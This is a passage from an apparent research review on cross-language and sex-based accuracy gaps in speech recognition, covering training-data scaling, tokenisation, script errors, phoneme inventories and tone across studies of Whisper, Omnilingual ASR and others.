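A newer comparison appears to show a more consistent difference in accuracy between men and women. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (López, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on Basque, Catalan, Galician, Portuguese and Spanish, with German and Turkish for comparison. Most systems had a lower error rate for men, and Canary-1B-v2 had the largest gap, at 17.1 points. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had almost no gap, and SeamlessM4T was slightly more accurate for women.

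The mix of languages could explain much of the gap between women and men. Basque makes up more than a third of the recordings labelled by sex, and Canary-1B-v2 does not support it and produced Basque transcripts that were close to random. Suppose López and colleagues pooled the languages, and a system got 10% of words wrong in other languages and 100% in Basque. If Basque made up 19 percentage points more of the women's speech than of the men's, that alone would produce a gap of 17.1 points. The two systems with little or no gap also had stable accuracy across languages, which fits this explanation. But López and colleagues describe the Omnilingual models as the most consistent across languages and don't count them among the equitable systems, so the mix of languages may not explain every gap.

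López and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need the same balance of men and women in every language. Herron and colleagues found a similar problem in Fair-Speech, where men's error rate was about twice women's. The men were much more likely than the women to be Black, and when men and women of the same age group, ethnicity, first language and economic background were compared, the gap was no longer significant. Women had the lower error rate in the Voice of India audit, so the Iberian gap may not run in the same direction elsewhere. Separate figures for men and women in each Iberian language would show whether the direction is consistent within those languages.

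## How much of the gap comes from unequal training data?

Unequal training data is probably the largest single cause of the accuracy gap between languages. In Whisper's results, the hours of transcribed speech in a language predict its error rate well, but languages with the same number of hours can have error rates that differ severalfold. Languages with little data also tend to differ from the rest in script, family and type of recording, so nobody has measured exactly how much of the gap is due to data alone.

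### How fast does error fall as data grows?

Whisper's training set has about 117,000 hours of transcribed speech in 96 languages other than English, and most of those languages have less than 1,000 hours each. Radford and colleagues plotted each language's word error rate (WER) on FLEURS against its training hours, with both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. The squared correlation was 0.83, so the line accounts for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the error rate. The WER halved for every 16-fold increase in hours. As a formula,

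$$\mathrm{WER} = k\,h^{-1/4}$$

where *h* is the number of hours and *k* is a constant. The exponent is −1/4 because $16^{-1/4}$ is one half.

Suppose a language with 100 hours of training data has a WER of 40%. The formula predicts 20% at 1,600 hours and 10% at 25,600, so the first halving takes 1,500 extra hours and the second takes 24,000. If one language has 10,000 hours and another has 10, the formula predicts a WER 5.6 times as high for the second. If the first language had a WER of 5%, the second would have 28%.

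Judging by the spread of the published error rates, such predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a prediction of 20% means roughly 13% to 31%.

The line also compares different languages, so it doesn't prove that more data would lower the error rate for any one of them. Radford and colleagues came closer to showing this when they trained the same medium-sized model on different fractions of the full dataset.

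| Hours of training data, all languages and tasks | Mean multilingual WER on FLEURS |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 29.2% |

The 16-fold increase from 3,405 to 54,486 hours divided the WER by 2.5, more than the line predicts. The final increase, which was 12.5-fold, divided it by only 1.25, where the line predicts 1.9. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model was too small or trained too briefly to benefit fully, or that adding more data was bringing diminishing gains.

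That experiment increased the data for every language at once, so some of each language's improvement may have come from the other languages' data. *WorldSpeech* (2026) avoids this by fine-tuning a Whisper model separately for each of eleven languages. WER fell with each increase in hours of training data, most steeply in the first 200 hours and more slowly after 500.

### Languages that do worse than their data predicts

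Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean were among the languages that did much worse than the line predicts. Radford and colleagues give three possible reasons: little may carry over to these languages from the Indo-European ones that dominate the training data, the software that splits text into tokens may suit them badly, or their transcripts may be of lower quality. All four languages are unrelated to Indo-European and use non-Latin scripts, so the line can't show which reason matters most.

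Counts of training hours can be wrong. Whisper's training data seemed to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish. Most of it was English audio with English captions, which a language detector had mislabelled as Welsh. This error affected translation, where the squared correlation between training hours and performance was only 0.24. Similar mistakes could affect transcription data.

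### Omnilingual ASR's results by amount of data

Keren and colleagues divided the languages of their largest model into three groups by hours of transcribed training speech.

| Training speech | Languages | Mean CER | Languages with a CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 hours | 249 | 3.13% | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | Under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Under 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

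Nearly all of the difference is between the languages with under 10 hours of training data and the rest, but the type of recording probably changes at the same point. The two upper groups have 1,130 languages in total, close to the 1,143 for which the researchers had readings of the New Testament. Many of the languages in the lowest group come from the researchers' new collection of spontaneous speech, for which they aimed to record about 10 hours per language. The character error rate (CER) is much higher on spontaneous speech than on the readings, so the 15-point gap between the top and bottom groups may come as much from the type of recording as from the number of hours.

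Accuracy also varies widely among languages in the lowest group. The confidence interval of ±1.2 points around the group's mean implies a standard deviation of about 14 points, nearly as large as the gap between the top and bottom groups.

Keren and colleagues also fine-tuned separate models for 11 languages with between 5 and 10 hours each.

| Language | Family | Hours | Best CER |
|---|---|---|---|
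| Puno Quechua | Quechuan | 9.9 | 1.6% |
| Upper Sorbian | Indo-European | 9.1 | 2.2% |
| Asturian | Indo-European | 8.1 | 3.3% |
| Central Kurdish | Indo-European | 9.1 | 4.5% |
| Dhivehi | Indo-European | 7.6 | 5.2% |
| Võro | Uralic | 9.5 | 5.7% |
| Luxembourgish | Indo-European | 8.5 | 7.4% |
| Aja | Atlantic-Congo | 9.5 | 8.1% |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | Atlantic-Congo | 6.5 | 15.1% |
| Igo | Atlantic-Congo | 7.2 | 16.5% |
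| Eloyi | Atlantic-Congo | 7.6 | 29.7% |

Eloyi, a language of Nigeria, and Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, had the same amount of training speech, but the error rate for Eloyi is nearly six times as high. The four Atlantic-Congo languages have the four highest error rates, which might reflect either language family or the type of recording. Those four probably come from the new spontaneous recordings, whereas Asturian, Central Kurdish and Luxembourgish come from FLEURS, which is read speech.

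*From Monolingual to Multilingual* (2026) controls for the amount of training data by training a shared model on equal hours of seven South African languages, all from one collection. With five hours per language, the word error rate ranged from 47.1% for Venda to 66.6% for Zulu. With ten hours, it ranged from 33.7% to 54.6%. Every language improved, but the gap between Venda and Zulu stayed at about 20 points. Both are Bantu languages, so a difference in language family can't explain the gap. Spelling may explain much of it, since a phrase written as one long word in Zulu is often written as several short words in Venda.

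### Rare words and unfamiliar spelling

The most direct effect of scarce data is that many words occur rarely or never in the training recordings. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 100 hours of English speech contain about a million words, so ten hours would contain about 100,000. A word that makes up one in 100,000 would occur about 100 times in 1,000 hours, but only once on average in ten hours, with a 37% chance of not occurring at all. Individual sounds are less of a problem because people produce roughly ten a second. Even a phoneme that makes up one sound in a thousand would occur hundreds of times in ten hours, though perhaps in only a few voices.

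The model also learns less about how people write the language. "Their" and "there" sound the same, so a recogniser has to use the surrounding words to choose between them. A decoder trained on few transcripts has little basis for that choice. Singh and colleagues tried to compensate with ordinary text, which is much easier to find than transcribed speech. They fed random numbers into Whisper's encoder in place of audio, left the encoder unchanged, and trained the decoder to predict the next token of the text. The training didn't help unless they also replaced the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. A shortage of text may therefore not have been the main obstacle.

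Whisper's tokeniser starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merges the most common sequences in the text used to build it. Because that text was mostly English, a common English word is often a single token, while words in rarer scripts stay split into several. A Latin letter takes one byte and a Malayalam letter takes three, so one Malayalam letter may need several tokens. Singh and colleagues found a median of 2.4 characters per token across 102 languages, but fewer than one in Brahmic scripts, which include Devanagari and Malayalam. When they built a separate tokeniser for each language, the median rose to 5.0.

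The more tokens a word is split into, the more chances the model has to make an error. If each token independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a two-token word would have a 2% chance of containing an error and a fifteen-token word a 14% chance. The real difference should be smaller, because most letters in a script share the same first bytes, which makes those bytes easy to predict.

Singh and colleagues found that the languages whose text became most compact with a new tokeniser tended to have the largest falls in character error rate, but the relationship was only moderate. Those languages often had high error rates to begin with, so they may have gained more from fine-tuning with any tokeniser.

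Script can matter more to a tokeniser than the amount of data does. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), which studies text models, reports that Hindi needs over four times as many tokens as English, far more than many Latin-script languages with less data. *The Limits of Data Scaling* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) counted how many different tokens Whisper considered while transcribing two hours of speech in each of 49 languages. Script explained 63% of the variation in this count between languages, and training hours only about 3%. Hours may still have a large effect on accuracy, because the study counted tokens rather than errors and had already excluded 16 languages with high error rates, where a shortage of data would probably show most.

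Tokenisation can't explain every gap, either. Keren and colleagues' models output single characters in all languages, and their error rates still differ widely.

### Wrong language, wrong script and repetition

Whisper can get a whole transcript wrong by choosing the wrong language at the start. On the 82 FLEURS languages for which it had training data, Whisper identified the language correctly 80.3% of the time. Users can set the language themselves, but when Liang and colleagues did so for every recording, Whisper still transcribed Lao speech as Thai and wrote Amharic in Latin letters.

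*Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (Rahman, 2026) measured how often models write in the wrong script. For ten models in ten languages, Rahman calculated the share of output characters in the right script, which requires no reference transcript. The share was below 10% in 21 of the 100 model-language combinations, and 20 of those involved Whisper, even though Rahman had set the language. Only 12 combinations fell between 10% and 90%, so models usually got the script either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

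Larger Whisper models often transcribed Bengali and Malayalam speech in Devanagari, as if it were Hindi. Only 0.8% of large-v3's output for Malayalam was in Malayalam script. Tamil had no such failures. The wrong script probably explains much of the 87-point gap between Malayalam and Tamil in Whisper large-v2's results on Common Voice.

A model may write in the wrong script even when it can produce the right one. When Rahman gave Google's Gemma 4 E2B Urdu speech and a general request to transcribe it, only 6.5% of the output was in Urdu script. Naming the language and script in the prompt raised the share to 97.0%. One likely cause is training data from the web. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) points out that the same language may appear in several scripts in such data. Keren and colleagues found that specifying the language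 and script for one of their models lowered its CER on Common Voice from 11.8% to 7.9%, mostly by preventing output in the wrong language or script.

Repetition can raise error rates even further. Whisper's smallest model wrote Somali in the correct script but had a WER of 458% because it kept repeating short phrases. The decoder relies partly on its own earlier output, so one repetition can make another more likely.

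*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) supports this explanation. When the researchers masked 30% of the audio in English recordings, the small Whisper model inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetition loops. The share was under 2% for Wav2Vec2, which doesn't have Whisper's type of decoder. Speech in an unfamiliar language may have a similar effect, because it also gives the decoder little usable information, but these tests covered only English. Newer systems still have the problem. *CAFE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR-0.6B looped or stopped early when it processed recordings in stretches of up to 20 minutes, with a WER of roughly 90% to 115%.

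### Do more hours help if the recordings are all alike?

Hours of audio are a poor measure of training data when the recordings are similar. *More Speaking or More Speakers?* (2022) compared training sets that each had 10 hours of transcribed speech. The WER was 28% with 24 speakers and 23% with 120. By Whisper's formula, the same improvement would take about 2.2 times as many hours. Beyond a certain number of speakers, adding more helped less.

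Topics and recording conditions matter too. Keren and colleagues trained models of the same size on three sets of recordings, each covering all the tested languages.

| Training recordings | CER on FLEURS | CER on Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| New Testament readings only | 35.7% | 43.4% |
| All collections except the one tested | 21.0% | 33.5% |
| All collections | 12.0% | 19.6% |

The second model never trained on the collection used to test it, but it did much better than the first. Some of that gain may come from extra training data, since the researchers didn't hold the total hours constant. The further gain in the last row shows how much it helps to train on recordings like those in the test. The effect was even larger for spontaneous speech in the 13 languages that older collections already covered, where training on the new recordings as well cut the CER from 39.5% to 11.5%.

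Having few speakers in a dataset also makes the test results less reliable. *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation* (2022) held out one speaker at a time for testing. The gap in WER between the easiest and hardest speaker was 12.7 points in Iban, a language of Borneo, and 54.7 points in Fongbe, a language of Benin. Some of the difference in WER between languages with little data may therefore come from which speakers were in the test set.

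### Why is family hard to separate from data?

Wealthy countries produce more captioned video, audiobooks and published parliamentary recordings, which developers can turn into training data. Many of the languages spoken in these countries are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, which existing tokenisers handle well. Language family is therefore associated with the amount of training data, script and wealth for historical reasons that have little to do with how easy a language is to recognise.

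Suppose every Indo-European language in a study has 1,600 hours of training speech and every Dravidian one has 100. Whisper's formula predicts twice the error rate for the Dravidian languages, even if family itself has no effect. Adjusting for hours wouldn't help, because the study has no languages from the two families with similar amounts of data to compare. Adjustment works better when the families overlap in hours, but some of the effect of data will still look like an effect of family if the hours are miscounted or ignore the variety of speakers.

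In *PazaBench* (2026), a benchmark of African languages, the median character error rate was 56.1% for Indo-European and 66.5% for Niger-Congo. Afrikaans, the only Indo-European language in the benchmark, may have benefited from its close relation to Dutch, which has far more training speech than most African languages. *MGhana-ST* (2026), a study of speech translation, found that training on several Ghanaian languages together lowered the score for Ewe from 15.5 to 8.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Ewe was the only language from its branch and the only one whose recordings came from a different source, and either difference could have caused the drop.

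A controlled comparison would need equal hours, similar numbers of speakers and the same kind of recording in every language, for both training and testing. It would also need pre-training audio that doesn't favour one family, and a score that doesn't penalise long words or variant spellings. To separate the effects of language family and script, researchers could convert all the transcripts to one alphabet or include several scripts within each family. Taguchi and Chiang equalised the training hours across languages, which is only one of these conditions.

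A controlled study would also need many languages from each family. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of 11 languages, and the error rates had a standard deviation of about 8 points. If languages in a controlled study varied as much, it would need about 45 per family to detect a 5-point gap and about 12 to detect a 10-point gap, based on Herron and colleagues' sample-size formula applied to languages instead of speakers. Omnilingual ASR's tests include only 22 Dravidian languages, so a study of those languages could easily miss a 5-point gap even if the training data were equal.

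## Do the sounds or the spelling of a language make it harder to recognise?

The writing system can greatly affect error rates, at least when a recogniser has little training data. The number of sounds in a language seems to matter much less. Some sounds are harder to recognise, including tones, long vowels and sounds that are rare in the training recordings, but they often have little effect on the average error rate because they make up little of the speech or the spelling leaves them out.

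### The same speech in different scripts

Taguchi and Chiang tested three possible sources of difficulty: a large number of graphemes, spelling that is hard to predict from pronunciation, and a large number of phonemes. They took a model with 300 million parameters, pre-trained on audio in 53 languages, and fine-tuned it separately for each of 25 languages on about 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) of transcribed speech. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, they also converted the transcripts to other scripts and trained a new model on each version. The Korean results appeared earlier, as a test of calibrated errors per second (CEPS). These are the others:

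| Language | Script | Graphemes | CER | CEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese characters | 2,155 | 62.81% | 2.65 |
| Chinese | Zhuyin, a phonetic script | 49 | 9.71% | 1.04 |
| Chinese | Pinyin, in Latin letters | 56 | 9.17% | 1.01 |
| Japanese | Chinese characters and kana | 1,702 | 58.12% | 7.21 |
| Japanese | Kana, a syllable script | 92 | 29.71% | 3.48 |
| Japanese | Latin letters | 27 | 17.09% | 2.91 |

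The character error rate (CER) for Chinese is almost seven times as high in characters as in Pinyin, partly because each Chinese character stands for a whole syllable. The ratio falls to 2.6 when measured by CEPS, which adjusts for this difference in unit size. If the assumptions behind CEPS are roughly right, characters caused more errors even after this adjustment.

One likely reason is that the training data contained too few examples of each character. The CEPS formula implies that a character lasts about 0.37 seconds and a Pinyin letter about 0.095. In 10,000 seconds, each of the 2,155 characters would occur on average about 12 times, and each Pinyin letter about 1,900 times.

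The other likely reason is that many characters sound alike. The Mandarin words for "he" and "she" are both *tā* but have different characters, so a recogniser has to choose between them from the context. Pinyin spells both words the same way, which removes the choice. The lower error rate therefore doesn't mean that a Chinese reader would prefer the Pinyin transcript.

More training might narrow the accuracy gap between scripts. With the ordinary Japanese script, the character error rate stayed above 100% for the first 5,800 training steps, compared with 1,800 for kana and 1,300 for Latin letters. Taguchi and Chiang acknowledge that a larger dataset or longer training could give different results.

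### Do a few more letters matter?

Across 17 combinations of language and script, the character error rate (CER) had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of graphemes. That figure depends on Chinese characters, the ordinary Japanese script and Korean syllable blocks, which each have at least 965 graphemes, while the other 14 combinations have between 27 and 92. Without those three, the correlation in the published scores is 0.46 and not statistically significant. In a separate analysis of phonographic scripts, which represent sounds fairly directly, Taguchi and Chiang found a correlation of 0.20.

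Scripts with thousands of graphemes are harder to recognise when data are scarce, but there is little evidence that a script with 100 graphemes is harder than one with 40. In this experiment, Hindi had 119 graphemes and a character error rate of 21.8%, while Tatar had 43 and an error rate of 21.4%. Script size is unlikely to explain much of the gap between Dravidian and Indo-Aryan languages, for example, because none of them has thousands of graphemes.

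To measure how far spelling departs from pronunciation, Taguchi and Chiang trained another model to spell a word from its phonemes and those of the three words on either side. They then calculated

$$S_w = \frac{\text{attention outside the word}}{\text{total attention}}$$

where attention is the weight that the model gives to each part of its input. If a word's sounds determine its spelling, the model has little reason to look at the neighbouring words. The average was 45% for the ordinary Japanese script, 39% for Chinese characters and 18% for German, and it had a correlation of 0.76 with the CER.

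This measure separates Chinese characters from alphabets but doesn't seem to rank alphabets well. English scored 19% and Italian 21%, although Italian spelling is far more regular. The measure also doesn't count the opposite irregularity, where one spelling has several pronunciations, such as the "gh" in "tough" and "ghost". That should matter less here, because a recogniser converts sound to spelling.

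### Does a larger phoneme inventory raise the error rate?

Over the same 17 combinations, the correlation between the CER and the number of phonemes was −0.37. It wasn't significant, and its sign was the opposite of what Taguchi and Chiang expected.

This is a poor test because the 17 combinations come from only 12 languages. Chinese appears three times with the same phoneme count but CERs from 9% to 63%, a spread that the phoneme count can't explain. With each language counted once, in its ordinary script, the correlation is −0.46 and still not significant.

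Languages with more phonemes tended to be easier to recognise as measured by CEPS (correlation −0.66), but much of this correlation comes from Japanese, which has the fewest phonemes of the 12 languages and the highest CEPS. With one row per language and Japanese left out, the correlation weakens to −0.43, which could easily be due to chance with 11 languages.

The other 13 languages in the study are more informative. Each appears once, and their inventories range from 30 to 68 phonemes. The table shows some of these languages. The phoneme counts are rounded averages of published descriptions.

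| Language | Phonemes | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Kabyle | 30 | 31.6% |
| Basque | 31 | 6.3% |
| Indonesian | 31 | 24.0% |
| Georgian | 34 | 14.7% |
| Hungarian | 52 | 15.4% |
| Abkhaz | 66 | 15.1% |
| Hindi | 68 | 21.8% |

Abkhaz has about twice as many phonemes as Georgian but nearly the same error rate. Across all 13 languages, the correlation between phoneme count and error rate is 0.04. With so few languages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. The paper's title says that phonological complexity "doesn't" hurt accuracy, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The results also come from a single pre-trained model that was already several years old in 2024.

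### Sounds that the model has not met before

Some phonemes might be hard for a recogniser because they were missing from its training data, which a count of phonemes doesn't capture. In *ASR2K*, Li, Metze and colleagues (2022) built recognisers for 1,909 languages without using any recordings of them. A model trained on eight widely spoken languages identified the phonemes. The system then estimated a new language's pronunciation rules from those of its closest relatives, and used lists of common words and word pairs to produce text. On Common Voice, it got 48% of phonemes wrong on average.

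Li and colleagues expected the worst results for sounds that are uncommon in Indo-European languages, such as the implosive consonants of many African languages, which speakers make by drawing air inwards. Their main example is Sochiapam Chinantec, a Mexican language with seven tones, which had a phoneme error rate of 73%. But the researchers had left tone out of the training data, so the model could not learn it.

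They also attribute Swedish's error rate of 67% to its complicated spelling. Maldivian (also called Dhivehi) had an error rate of 80% because the pronunciation model could barely handle its script. Keren and colleagues later got a CER of 5.2% for the language, so neither its sounds nor its script was a lasting obstacle.

A stricter test of unfamiliar sounds uses clicks, which are common in some languages of southern Africa and almost absent elsewhere. In *Pretrained self-supervised speech models can recognize unseen consonants*, Taguchi, Le Ferrand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on G|ui, which has 52 click consonants, and West !Xoon, which has 43. Five of the models were pre-trained on data that included a few click languages, and the other two were pre-trained only on English. Error rates were lower for clicks than for other sounds, and the English-only models did best overall.

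Taguchi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.016 for the advantage of clicks. That is the chance that seven coin tosses all land the same way, so it shows only that all seven models agreed and doesn't account for how few speakers or languages the study covers. Still, a model can learn a sound that wasn't in its pre-training audio. Clicks may be easy to recognise because they are acoustically distinctive, and human listeners also identify them well. Although clicks are rare worldwide, recordings of G|ui contain plenty of them.

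Vowels caused more trouble. Of the errors on short *a*, 21% were confusions with long *a* and 8% with its nasal counterpart. These distinctions are a matter of degree, whereas a click is either there or not. (A recogniser may never receive the clicks, however. Nakagawa, one of the researchers, reports that noise reduction in video-call software sometimes removes them.)

### Rare or complex?

Archi and Rutul, two related languages of the Caucasus, have some of the largest consonant inventories outside the click languages. In *Hard to Be Heard*, Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger (2026) fine-tuned several models on 45 minutes of Archi and 75 minutes of Kina, a variety of Rutul. The Archi recordings are of two trained speakers reading aloud, while the Rutul recordings contain spontaneous and often noisy speech from about 15 people. Archi has more phonemes, but its best character error rate was lower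 (9.9% against 19.8% for Rutul), probably because of the difference in recordings.

The researchers scored each phoneme separately. Precision is the share of a phoneme's appearances in the output that are correct. Recall is the share of its real occurrences that the recogniser finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

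Suppose a sound occurs ten times, and the recogniser writes it eight times, six of them correctly. Precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.67. These are average scores for one of the models:

| Type of sound | Archi | Kina Rutul |
|---|---|---|
| Plain consonants | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ejective consonants (released with a burst from a closed throat) | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Labialised consonants (with rounded lips) | 0.22 | 0.36 |
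| Plain vowels | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Long vowels | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Pharyngealised vowels (with a tightened throat) | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Akavarapu and colleagues defined a phoneme's complexity as one plus the number of extra features, so a plain *k* counts as 1 and an ejective *k* with rounded lips counts as 3. For this model, the correlation between complexity and average F1 was −0.92 in Rutul but only −0.36 in Archi.

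Complex sounds also tend to be rare, so the researchers looked at frequency next. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of individual phonemes:

$$F_1 = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}}$$

Here *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the number of training examples, *L* is the score that common phonemes approach, *k* is the steepness of the curve and $x_0$ is the value of *x* at which the score reaches half of *L*. For example, if *L* is 0.9, *k* is 4 and $x_0$ is 1.6, the expected score is 0.07 with 10 examples, 0.45 with 40 and 0.83 with 160. For most of the fine-tuned models, the curve explained between 45% and 70% of the variation in scores. Scores typically reached half of *L* at about 40 examples in Archi and 125 in Rutul. The researchers suggest aiming for about 100 examples per phoneme in new recordings.

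Akavarapu and colleagues write in their abstract that scarcity explains many of these errors better than complexity does, but in their conclusion they write only that frequency predicts the errors equally well. Their analysis supports only the claim in the conclusion, because they never put frequency and complexity into the same model. If nearly all the complex sounds are rare, either rarity or complexity could be causing the errors.

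Whisper recognised several very rare Archi phonemes better than the curve predicts. Many rare sounds with high scores were variants of common ones, such as a long or pharyngealised *a*, so a model may need fewer examples of a sound that resembles one it already recognises. This is evidence against a rule of 100 examples for every sound.

Long *a* in Rutul is evidence that rarity is not the whole explanation. It occurs 25 times in the seven-minute test. If it is as common in the 75 minutes of training speech, the models had more than 250 examples, about twice the typical midpoint. Yet two of the better models had F1 scores of only 0.15 and 0.08 for it. Either vowel length is hard to recognise in itself, or the transcribers marked it inconsistently.

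Many other phonemes occur only one to six times in the test, so a single error can greatly change their scores. A longer test could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing complex and plain sounds that have equal numbers of training examples.

### Why is inventory size a crude measure?

A recogniser can do very badly on rare sounds without raising a language's overall error rate much. Suppose a language has 40 phonemes that each make up 0.1% of its speech. Getting every one of them wrong adds only 4 percentage points to the phoneme error rate. This may be why Taguchi and Chiang found no effect of phoneme inventory size, while Akavarapu and colleagues found recognisers failing completely on rare phonemes.

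Moscoso del Prado Martín and Salhan (2026) found in *The Distribution of Phoneme Frequencies across the World's Languages* that languages with more phonemes also tend to use them less evenly. They measured evenness with entropy, the average uncertainty about which phoneme will occur, as a share of the maximum for an inventory of that size. Their model predicts 91% for Central Rotokas, which has 11 phonemes, and 71% for East Taa, which has 160. By that estimate, Rotokas is as unpredictable as a language with 9 equally common phonemes and East Taa as one with 37, a roughly fourfold difference, although East Taa has nearly 15 times as many phonemes.

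Languages also restrict which sounds can follow one another. These restrictions are known as phonotactics. English has the word "brick" and could have "blick", but not "bnick". Pimentel, Roark and Cotterell (2020), in *Phonotactic Complexity and its Trade-offs*, measured them by training a model to predict each phoneme of a word from the ones before it:

$$\text{bits per phoneme} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

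where $x_i$ is the *i*th phoneme in a sequence of *n*. If eight phonemes are always equally likely to come next, the result is 3 bits. For German it was 3.23, equivalent to a choice among about nine phonemes, although German has around 40.

Across 106 languages, average word length had a correlation of −0.74 with bits per phoneme, a measure of how unpredictable a language's sounds are, but only about −0.05 with the number of phonemes. Languages with less predictable sounds tend to have shorter words, while the number of phonemes is a poor guide to either predictability or word length. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of Mandarin, which has an above-average number of phonemes if tones are counted but allows only two consonants at the end of a syllable. Some languages, such as Turkish, require the vowels in a word to match. When the researchers scrambled the vowels in ten languages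 with such a rule, bits per phoneme rose by about 16%.

A recogniser can use a language's phonotactics, the patterns in how its sounds combine, to fill in a sound it missed, but only if it has learned the right patterns. *How Phonotactics Affect Multilingual and Zero-shot ASR Performance* (2020) reports that patterns learned from many languages together made a multilingual recogniser worse, while patterns from the target language alone worked better. Neither Taguchi and Chiang nor Akavarapu and colleagues tested whether phonotactic complexity predicts recognition errors, so its effect on the gaps between languages is unknown.

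The number of phonemes in a language is partly a matter of opinion. Linguists disagree about whether a long vowel is a separate phoneme and whether a diphthong, such as the vowel in "my", is one sound or two. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) gives 28 vowel categories for a set of English recordings and then merges them into 12. Estimates of the number of consonants in Archi range from 73 to 81.

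### Tone

Tone matters a great deal for recognising a tonal language. According to *Measuring the Functional Load of Phonological Contrasts*, a Mandarin recogniser that ignores tone can do no better than one that identifies tone but ignores vowels.

Liang and Levow (2025), in *Tone in Perspective*, found that removing the pitch changes from recordings reduced recognition accuracy much more in tonal languages than in others. Liang and Zerong, in *The Tonogenesis Continuum in Tibetan*, applied the same method to closely related Tibetan varieties. Accuracy fell least in the Amdo dialects, which have no tones, more in the Kham dialects, and severely in the fully tonal Ü-Tsang varieties. These varieties are all Tibetan, so differences in language family can't explain why the effect varied.

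These experiments show that recognisers use pitch where it distinguishes words, but not that tonal languages are harder to recognise when the pitch is intact. Taguchi and Chiang's Pinyin result suggests that they need not be. Pinyin marks tones with accents, and the model still got only 9.17% of characters wrong. Of the other 24 languages, only English, Basque and German had lower error rates.

Other results are much worse. *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (2025) reports that two models, after fine-tuning, got 30% to 38% of tones, nasal vowels and long consonants wrong in Cicipu, a Nigerian language. They did about as badly on vowel length in Mocho', a Mayan language that doesn't mark tone in its spelling. In the earlier Yoruba experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the middle tone was the hardest. They also found a tone error rate of 40% in Uneme, an endangered language of Nigeria,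 slightly higher than in Yoruba.

The figures for Yoruba and Uneme may exaggerate how hard tone is to recognise, because Chen and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the decoder. If the encoder had learned to discard pitch in pre-training, training the decoder couldn't restore it. In the G|ui study, freezing most of a model nearly doubled the phoneme error rate. Training the whole model on Yoruba would show how many of the tone errors remain.

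Whisper's output for Hmong suggests that a model that hasn't learned a language's tones or words can transcribe its speech as words from another language. In Hmong, the syllable *lia* can carry seven tones. *SITA* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3, which doesn't support Hmong, never produced the right syllable and wrote English names such as "Leah" instead. A model trained to distinguish tones got the syllable right every time, and its only errors were confusions between tones. Both models were tested on single words, without the context a sentence would provide.

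Training one model on tonal and non-tonal languages creates another difficulty. A Vietnamese transcript may mark a vowel with its tone, while an English one contains only the plain vowel. If the model treats the two as unrelated outputs, it can't easily use the English examples to learn the Vietnamese vowel. The method in *Latent Softmax for Data-Efficient Phoneme-Based Multilingual ASR Across Tonal and Non-Tonal Languages* (2026) groups the tone-marked versions under the plain vowel, so transcripts without tones can help the model learn all of them.

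Spelling determines whether tone errors affect a recogniser's score. If a language's writing omits tone, confusing two tones doesn't count as an error as long as the recogniser writes the right letters. Taguchi and colleagues removed the tone marks from their G|ui and West !Xoon transcripts because only some of the transcripts had them. Their error rates therefore exclude tone errors, although in both languages tone may be harder to recognise than the clicks.

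### Can 168 features explain 40 languages?

Gonzalez and colleagues looked across the whole of grammar for features that might affect recognition. For each of their 40 languages, they took 168 features from the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, which records, for example, how many consonants a language has and whether the verb comes before the object. They then used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate how much each feature helped to predict the word error rates (WERs) of Whisper and SeamlessM4T.

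With four times as many features as languages, some will match the error rates by chance. Even if none of the 168 features had any effect, about eight would appear significant if each were tested at the usual 5% threshold. The languages also aren't independent cases, because most are Indo-European and share many features through common descent. For Whisper, half of the semantic features fell in the most important group, but that is only four of eight features.

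Gonzalez and colleagues also ran a significance test for each feature, comparing a model containing the feature and the language family with one containing only the feature. A significant result means that family helps to predict the error rate even when the feature is known, not that the feature matters. If a feature fully explained the differences between families, adding family would not improve the model, and the feature would not count as significant.

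The researchers nevertheless treat the significant features as predictors of error, and conclude that SeamlessM4T depends more on syntax and Whisper more on word structure. The shares of significant features in each area are easier to interpret beside the shares of all features:

| Area | Share of all 168 features | Share of significant features, SeamlessM4T | Share of significant features, Whisper |
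|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Word structure | 36% | 39% | 55% |
| Syntax and meaning | 52% | 50% | 36% |

SeamlessM4T's shares are close to those from picking features at random. Syntax has the largest share because the atlas has more features for syntax than for anything else.

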